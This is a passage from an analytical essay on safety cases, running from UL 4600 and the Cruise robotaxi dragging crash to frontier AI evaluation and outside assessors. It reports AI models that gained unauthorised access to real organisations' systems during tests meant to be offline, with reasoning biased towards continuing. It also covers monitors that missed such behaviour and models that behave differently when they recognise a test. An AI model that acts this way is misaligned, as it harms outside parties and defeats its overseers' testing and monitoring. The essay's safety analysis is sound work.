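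The standard also covers what happens after deployment. When a company updates its software, it must deal with the risks of the update, consider whether the indicators need to change, and keep track of which version produced which data. These rules push the company to explain why it thinks the old evidence still applies to the new version.

### The Cruise crash as a worked example

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She got across the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The impact threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started toward the side of the road,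 dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from a partly redacted investigation report that Cruise commissioned. Koopman recommends assuming that the report shows the company in the best possible light.

Suppose Cruise's safety case had claimed that "after a collision the vehicle does no further harm". The breakdown below illustrates how engineers might support that claim. Neither Cruise nor Koopman drew it up, but the facts in the last column come from Koopman's analysis.

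| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a collision and what kind it is | Crash tests with dummies from many angles, including close to the bumper, where the car's own body blocks its laser sensors | The car took a frontal impact for a side impact |
| Before it moves, the car knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath | Tests in which the car loses track of a pedestrian; camera images of people partly under a car | The car lost track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her. A side camera showed her legs, but the software never identified them |
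| The car stays where it is until a remote assistant has checked the scene | Review of the software that takes over after a collision; timed drills with assistants | The car was already moving when the assistants connected, within five seconds of the impact |
| If the car does move, it stops at the first sign of an obstruction | Track tests with a weighted dummy under the car | A front wheel spun 3.8 seconds after the impact, but the car didn't come to rest until 8.8 seconds |

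The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact, and it did so. This response relied on the false assumption that the car would identify what it had hit and where the person was. If that had been true, leaving the traffic lane might well have been safer.

Koopman suspects that Cruise chose this behaviour because the city and the public had complained so much about its cars blocking traffic. If so, the company's aim of keeping lanes clear conflicted with its aim of not moving after a crash. A good safety case would have put both aims in the same tree, and somebody would have had to decide which took priority.

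An indicator for the second sub-claim could count how often a car loses track of a pedestrian who is still within a few metres of it. This can happen without a collision, so a large fleet would gather data every day. Another indicator, with a threshold of zero, could count how often a car drives off after any contact without waiting for an assistant to reply. If Cruise's cars had reacted to minor bumps in the same way, this indicator would have revealed the problem before anybody was trapped, which the company's injury rate would not have done.

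Cruise kept its fleet running the next day. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case", and pointed to the company's overall safety record. A good record is no defence when the threshold is zero, because a single dragging falsifies the claim. A company can respond to a falsified claim by lowering the speed limit, shrinking the operating area or, in the extreme, grounding the fleet. Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that a company should stop operations as a reflex after a crash this serious.

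The right sub-claims are much easier to draw up after the crash than before it. During the first analysis, Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that people do get hit and thrown into other lanes, so engineers should have foreseen it. He doesn't know whether Cruise had identified the risk and accepted it or had never identified it.

### How test miles enter the case

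A safety case still uses testing, as evidence for particular claims. For example, road tests can support the claim that a simulator is realistic, and thousands of simulated collisions can then support a claim about how the car behaves after a collision.

Koopman and Wagner show why this still leaves a lot of doubt. They imagine a developer that runs 10 billion miles in simulation, bases the simulator on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checks it with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recorded data and a 90% chance of not appearing in the road tests. If there are many different kinds of such rare events (a heavy tail), the cars will regularly meet ones that nobody has simulated.

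So a company can't be confident before deployment that its car is safe enough, because only deployment will produce the data it needs. Koopman and Wagner propose an approach they call positive trust balance. The company may deploy once the evidence supports a reasonable *expectation* that the car will be safe enough, even though the error bars still include unacceptable outcomes. It must also have tested as far as practicable and followed rigorous engineering practice. After deployment, it must investigate near misses as well as crashes and fix their causes, which requires a strong safety culture. Koopman and Wagner explicitly rule out releasing a poor car on the grounds that later updates will fix it.

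This is a more honest account of how companies deploy cars than any claim to have proved safety in advance. But other road users bear the remaining risk, and their main protection is the company's promise to react to warnings. Cruise had about the clearest warning a company can get and kept driving. Koopman and Wagner would reply that Cruise lacked the safety culture their approach depends on. That is surely right, but regulators learned this only after the crash. UL 4600 highly recommends that companies measure their safety culture, but this helps only if companies with a bad safety culture measure it honestly.

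### Criticisms of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which is confirmation bias. Calling a scenario an "insane hypothetical" might be an example of this. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*, as a good hazard analysis does.

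UL 4600 provides some protection against this bias. Outsiders wrote the prompt elements, so a company has to consider dangers its own engineers might have preferred to ignore, and it uses the indicators to collect evidence against the case for as long as the cars are running. Ratiu and colleagues go further and write a counter-claim against each part of an argument they doubt, then look for evidence that the counter-claim is true. These measures reduce the bias but don't remove it, because the company still chooses the thresholds, and an assessor who checks for completeness may not look for a danger that is missing from both the case and the checklist.

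A safety case failed badly in Britain. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as paperwork and missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

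Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter and having the people who operate the aircraft do more of the work. UL 4600's 281-page checklist seems to conflict with that advice, and a company could easily fill in every line without thinking about any of them. Koopman responds that companies only have to address the items that matter to their vehicle. Indicators are a better answer, because data from the road can contradict a safety case that nobody has read since the assessor signed it, although somebody still has to act on the data.

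The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would bring safety cases for automated vehicles into federal law. The main objection is that the company would write the case, decide how much risk is acceptable and then conclude that it had met its own standard. This objection is more serious because UL 4600 accepts an assessor employed by the company, and the Nimrod safety case failed even with an independent adviser.

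American carmakers already certify their own cars, as supporters can point out, but they do so against federal standards with numerical requirements, and the regulator can buy a car and repeat the test. Nobody outside the company can repeat a test that the company defined itself and kept private. Cruise shows the risk of relying on a company's candour. More than 100 of its staff knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators, yet its first two written reports to the federal regulator left it out.

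Whatever happens to the bill, a safety case would be more useful to regulators if they could read the evidence, see when an indicator crosses its threshold, and compare the car with a minimum standard that the company didn't set. California's 2026 rules give regulators some access to the evidence. The federal government was working in July 2026 on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Those requirements could provide part of that minimum standard by setting some of the pass/fail criteria that UL 4600 leaves out.

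It is hard to say whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that most of the literature offered opinions or advice on writing safety cases, with little data on whether they work. The industries that adopted them usually changed other things too. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases offshore but also gave the industry a different regulator, so a later improvement could be due to either change. For self-driving cars, researchers would want to compare the crash rates of companies that conform to UL 4600 with those of companies that don't, but a company doesn't have to disclose whether it conforms.

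## What carries over to safety cases for frontier AI

Koopman retired from Carnegie Mellon in 2025 and is broadening his work beyond cars. His 2025 book, *Embodied AI Safety*, covers AI that acts in the physical world, and his talk of the same name uses both drones and robotaxis as examples. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he told the Center for Auto Safety that the lessons of the robotaxi industry apply to anything with AI in it.

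In a November 2025 podcast interview, Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, Koopman argues that a chatbot generates text with no regard for whether it is true. He dislikes the word "hallucination" because it implies that the system could know the difference. His description fits a chatbot answering from memory better than it fits the agents of 2026, which can run code and check the results. His practical advice doesn't depend on that claim, though. He says anyone using a chatbot should ask what it could get wrong that would cause a large loss, what would prevent that loss, and whether the prevention would work. He doubts that a bored person checking the output is much protection, because a driver whose car has stopped at a thousand red lights won't be ready when it runs one. Being right 99% of the time is very good for machine learning, he says, but a life-critical system needs "six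 more nines", which means one failure in 100 million instead of one in 100.

Koopman also warns, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, that there may be nobody to answer for the harm a robotaxi causes if the law treats its remote operators as mere assistants. He wants the manufacturer to owe the same duty of care as the person the machine replaces. One part of his series *A practical list of embodied AI safety concerns* deals with harmful content from language models.

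Koopman says much less about frontier models, and when the podcast's host asked him about the singularity, he said he had no opinion. Applying his work to catastrophic risks from frontier AI therefore means extending it, and he might not accept every extension.

### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Two papers applied safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might make. It can argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around the model would stop one, or that the model could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to. For much more powerful systems, they added a fourth option, deferring to credible AI advisers. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues described a procedure in which the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent third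 party reviews it, and a board or regulator reads it. The paper named autonomous vehicles as one precedent.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of this work, points out that both papers justify safety cases by their use in safety-critical industries. This is weaker support than it sounds, because there is little data on whether safety cases reduce accidents in those industries. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) adds that a safety case is both a document and a shared way of managing safety, and a developer can't acquire the latter by copying the format.

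Later work has been more practical. Hilton and colleagues (2025), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that writing safety cases would help companies keep the safety commitments many of them made in 2024. Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how confident a reader should be in one such case, an argument that a model is too weak to help much with cyberattacks. They found this hard, but identified ways to improve the case in the process.

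*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) has the most direct link to Koopman because it borrows safety performance indicators from UL 4600 by name.

Among developers, Anthropic has come closest to publishing a full safety case. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 presents an argument about the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, summarises "Anthropic's case" in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and assesses its evidence and rigour. METR (2026) also reviewed a second Anthropic argument, about catastrophic risk from models that automate research. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2025 how tests of stealth and situational awareness could support a case that a model can't scheme successfully. OpenAI evidently keeps something similar in-house, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded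 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists "safety case documentation" among the materials Transluce staff may read there.

### Benchmark prompts and test miles

Passing many benchmark prompts is much like accumulating miles. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10 million uses. A test of 100,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the failure, since e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99. If people then use the model a billion times, it should fail about 100 times. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million prompts without a failure.

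Thirty million prompts are much easier to run than 275 million miles are to drive, because a developer can run them in parallel without putting anyone on the road at risk. For short exchanges, the amount of testing needed is therefore less of an obstacle than it is for cars. Long tasks are harder to test in such numbers. Some of Anthropic's security tests involved 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, and 30 million ten-hour runs would take 10,000 copies of a model nearly three and a half years.

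Somebody also has to recognise the failures. A model right at the limit would fail about three times in 30 million prompts. If the grader raises a false alarm once per thousand answers, somebody would have to find those three failures among about 30,000 false alarms.

Testers can do better by replacing ordinary prompts with ones written to make the failure more common. If it is a thousand times as common, 100,000 of these prompts are equivalent to 100 million ordinary ones, and the chance of missing the failure drops below 0.005%. But testers can only do this for failures they have thought of, which is also Koopman's objection to simulation. If the risk has a heavy tail, much of it will come from failures they haven't thought of. Small changes in input can also change a system's behavior. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* compares a car that behaves differently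 when the sun is at another angle with a language model whose reply changes when the user reorders the words. A good test result on one wording may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will respond to another.

### The tests that were not offline

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had wrongly assumed its models had no internet access during some of its tests. Before releasing a model, the company switches off the model's cyber safeguards and tests how well the model can break into computers. An outside partner had built some of these tests, with instructions that described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

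Anthropic published no safety case for the tests themselves, but if it had written one, the top claim might have been "testing a model without its safeguards harms nobody outside the test". Two sub-claims would support it: the test environment is cut off from the internet, and if it isn't, the model stops when it reaches a real system. The first was false, and the evidence for the second was poor. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model did stop once it realised where it was, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept going. The company's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

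In July, Anthropic explained the incidents as something close to an operational failure, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Better isolation would not have prevented a separate incident mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions, using internet access that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it.

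The investigation also shows how much a failure rate depends on what the developer divides by. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents involving seven runs, or one run in 69 million. Most of the extra transcripts presumably gave the model no comparable opportunity, so quoting the second figure as a safety record would be like comparing a robotaxi's record on quiet streets with the national average.

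### Checklists, indicators and updates

UL 4600's checklist of "prompt elements" (unrelated to chatbot prompts) is the part that transfers most easily. Koopman says in the podcast that before a submarine's first dive after leaving port, two people separately check the position of hundreds of valves, because one wrong valve could kill everyone aboard. A similar checklist item for frontier AI is "Is the test environment cut off from the internet, and who has confirmed it?" Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

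A hazard list only helps with dangers that somebody has already written down. Anthropic, for example, had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Carmakers can draw on a century of crashes when they write such lists, but frontier developers have only a few years of incidents, many involving models they have since replaced. Koopman recommends keeping a log of hazards and carrying it from one project to the next. Companies would learn faster if they also used each other's logs, and Anthropic has modelled one of its new tests partly on an incident at OpenAI.

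Indicators also carry over, with more complications. Cârlan and colleagues propose software that links each claim in a safety case to measurements, so that developers can see which claims to revisit when a measurement breaches its threshold. For the tests above, an indicator could count supposedly offline runs that contact a public internet address, with a threshold of zero. Anthropic's later search began by looking for traces of such contact. If the company had run that check continuously on its offline tests, it could have found the problem in January 2026 instead of that summer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system that January. The check needs a narrow scope, though, because Anthropic's crude filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts when run across all 481 million.

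Some indicators can fail together with the thing they monitor. Koopman calls this a common cause failure. His example is the DC-10 airliner, whose three hydraulic lines all ran under one floor, so the floor's collapse severed them all. A monitor that relies on the model's own account has a similar weakness. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably in later tests.

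Updates are harder to handle for frontier AI than for cars. A company that revises its driving software can try to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. A frontier developer releases a new model because it can do more, so any argument that the old one was too weak to be dangerous may no longer hold. Anthropic's argument about automated research covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so a more capable successor needs a new one. Behaviour can also change a lot between models. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it will struggle to argue that a future model won't have it.

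Reviewing each new case also takes time. METR reviewed the February 11 version of the sabotage report and then a revised version from March 3, and promised to review it again if the public text changed significantly.

### Outside assessors

UL 4600 allows an assessor employed by the company, who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete. Practice in frontier AI has started to go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company, and announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access. METR judges the substance of Anthropic's arguments as well as their completeness.

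Access has already had one unplanned benefit. Anthropic found the fourth security incident, which its own search had missed, while assembling transcripts to give METR.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that external evaluators want to work inside AI companies because testing only the final model misses risks from models the developer uses internally before release, and can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every use. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

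Transluce's terms support this. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

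Redaction limits what the public can learn even from an assessor with good access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a serious reason, which was that the material could speed up competitors. But readers have to trust METR that the evidence supports the conclusions, when a safety case is supposed to show them how it does. Redactions can be less extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

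According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an auditor doesn't by itself determine what the auditor may see and publish.

### Where frontier AI differs from cars

A robotaxi company can limit its safety case to an operational design domain, for example by keeping its cars out of the snow. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable domain, because users bring it whatever they like. Koopman sees a problem with relying on a defined environment even for cars. In his slides *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he asks whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken, because it refers to a given operating environment, while real environments change and nobody can define them completely.

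Frontier developers can set some boundaries by limiting which tools a model may use or by adding safeguards. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A claim can therefore be true of the released product but false of the model without its safeguards, so the safety case has to specify which one it covers. Developers can also address one risk at a time, as Anthropic does with sabotage and automated research. That makes each argument manageable, but a danger that falls between two narrow cases may be left out of both.

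Robotaxis can be compared with the human death rate, although it is a flawed baseline. Nobody has a comparable rate for AI catastrophes, and developers can't wait for one to emerge. If frontier models have been in wide use for four years without a catastrophe, the zero-failure formula supports only the claim that catastrophes happen less often than three times in four years. Developers therefore have to argue from the model's abilities and the controls around it. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence in such arguments.

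Koopman's preferred comparison would work better as a standard for ordinary agent work. He told the podcast that he would judge a machine case by case against a competent and careful person in the same position. A careful human tester who saw signs that a target belonged to a real company would have stopped and asked, and Claude Opus 4.7 didn't. The comparison doesn't establish how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

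Failure rates from ordinary use can understate the risk from deliberate misuse. Most people on the road aren't trying to make a robotaxi crash, and UL 4600 leaves out most of information security. Koopman describes an attacker as someone who looks for holes in the safety case, finds an event that the engineers assumed would never happen, and makes it happen. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), he lists preventing intentional abuse among the unsolved challenges for autonomous systems. If ordinary users of an AI model encounter a failure once in 10 million uses, an attacker may be able to find it, repeat it at will and share it. The estimate of 100 failures in a billion uses would then be far too low.

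A developer facing attackers does better to measure the effort an attack takes than its frequency. Clymer and colleagues proposed this in a 2025 paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer hires experts to try to get past the safeguards, then uses the time they took to estimate how many real attackers would give up. The estimate goes out of date when somebody publishes an easier method, so this kind of safety case depends heavily on monitoring after release.

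Finally, a frontier model may behave differently because it recognises a test. The nearest precedent in cars is Volkswagen's diesel software, which detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers designed that software to do so, but a frontier model can behave this way without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

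The zero-failure calculation assumes that the failure rate is the same in testing as in use. If a model recognises a fraction f of its tests and reliably behaves well in those, n tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as (1 − f)n tests it doesn't recognise. At f = 0.9, the 30 million prompts count as 3 million. If the model recognises every test, the prompts provide no evidence about its failure rate in use.

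Anthropic's incidents show the opposite error, in which models treated the real world as a test. This makes its follow-up results hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions in the simulated exercise only after correctly stating that it was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 did until Anthropic reran the scenario with unambiguous evidence that it was real. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will therefore also examine what models do during internal deployment, when they do real work for the company.
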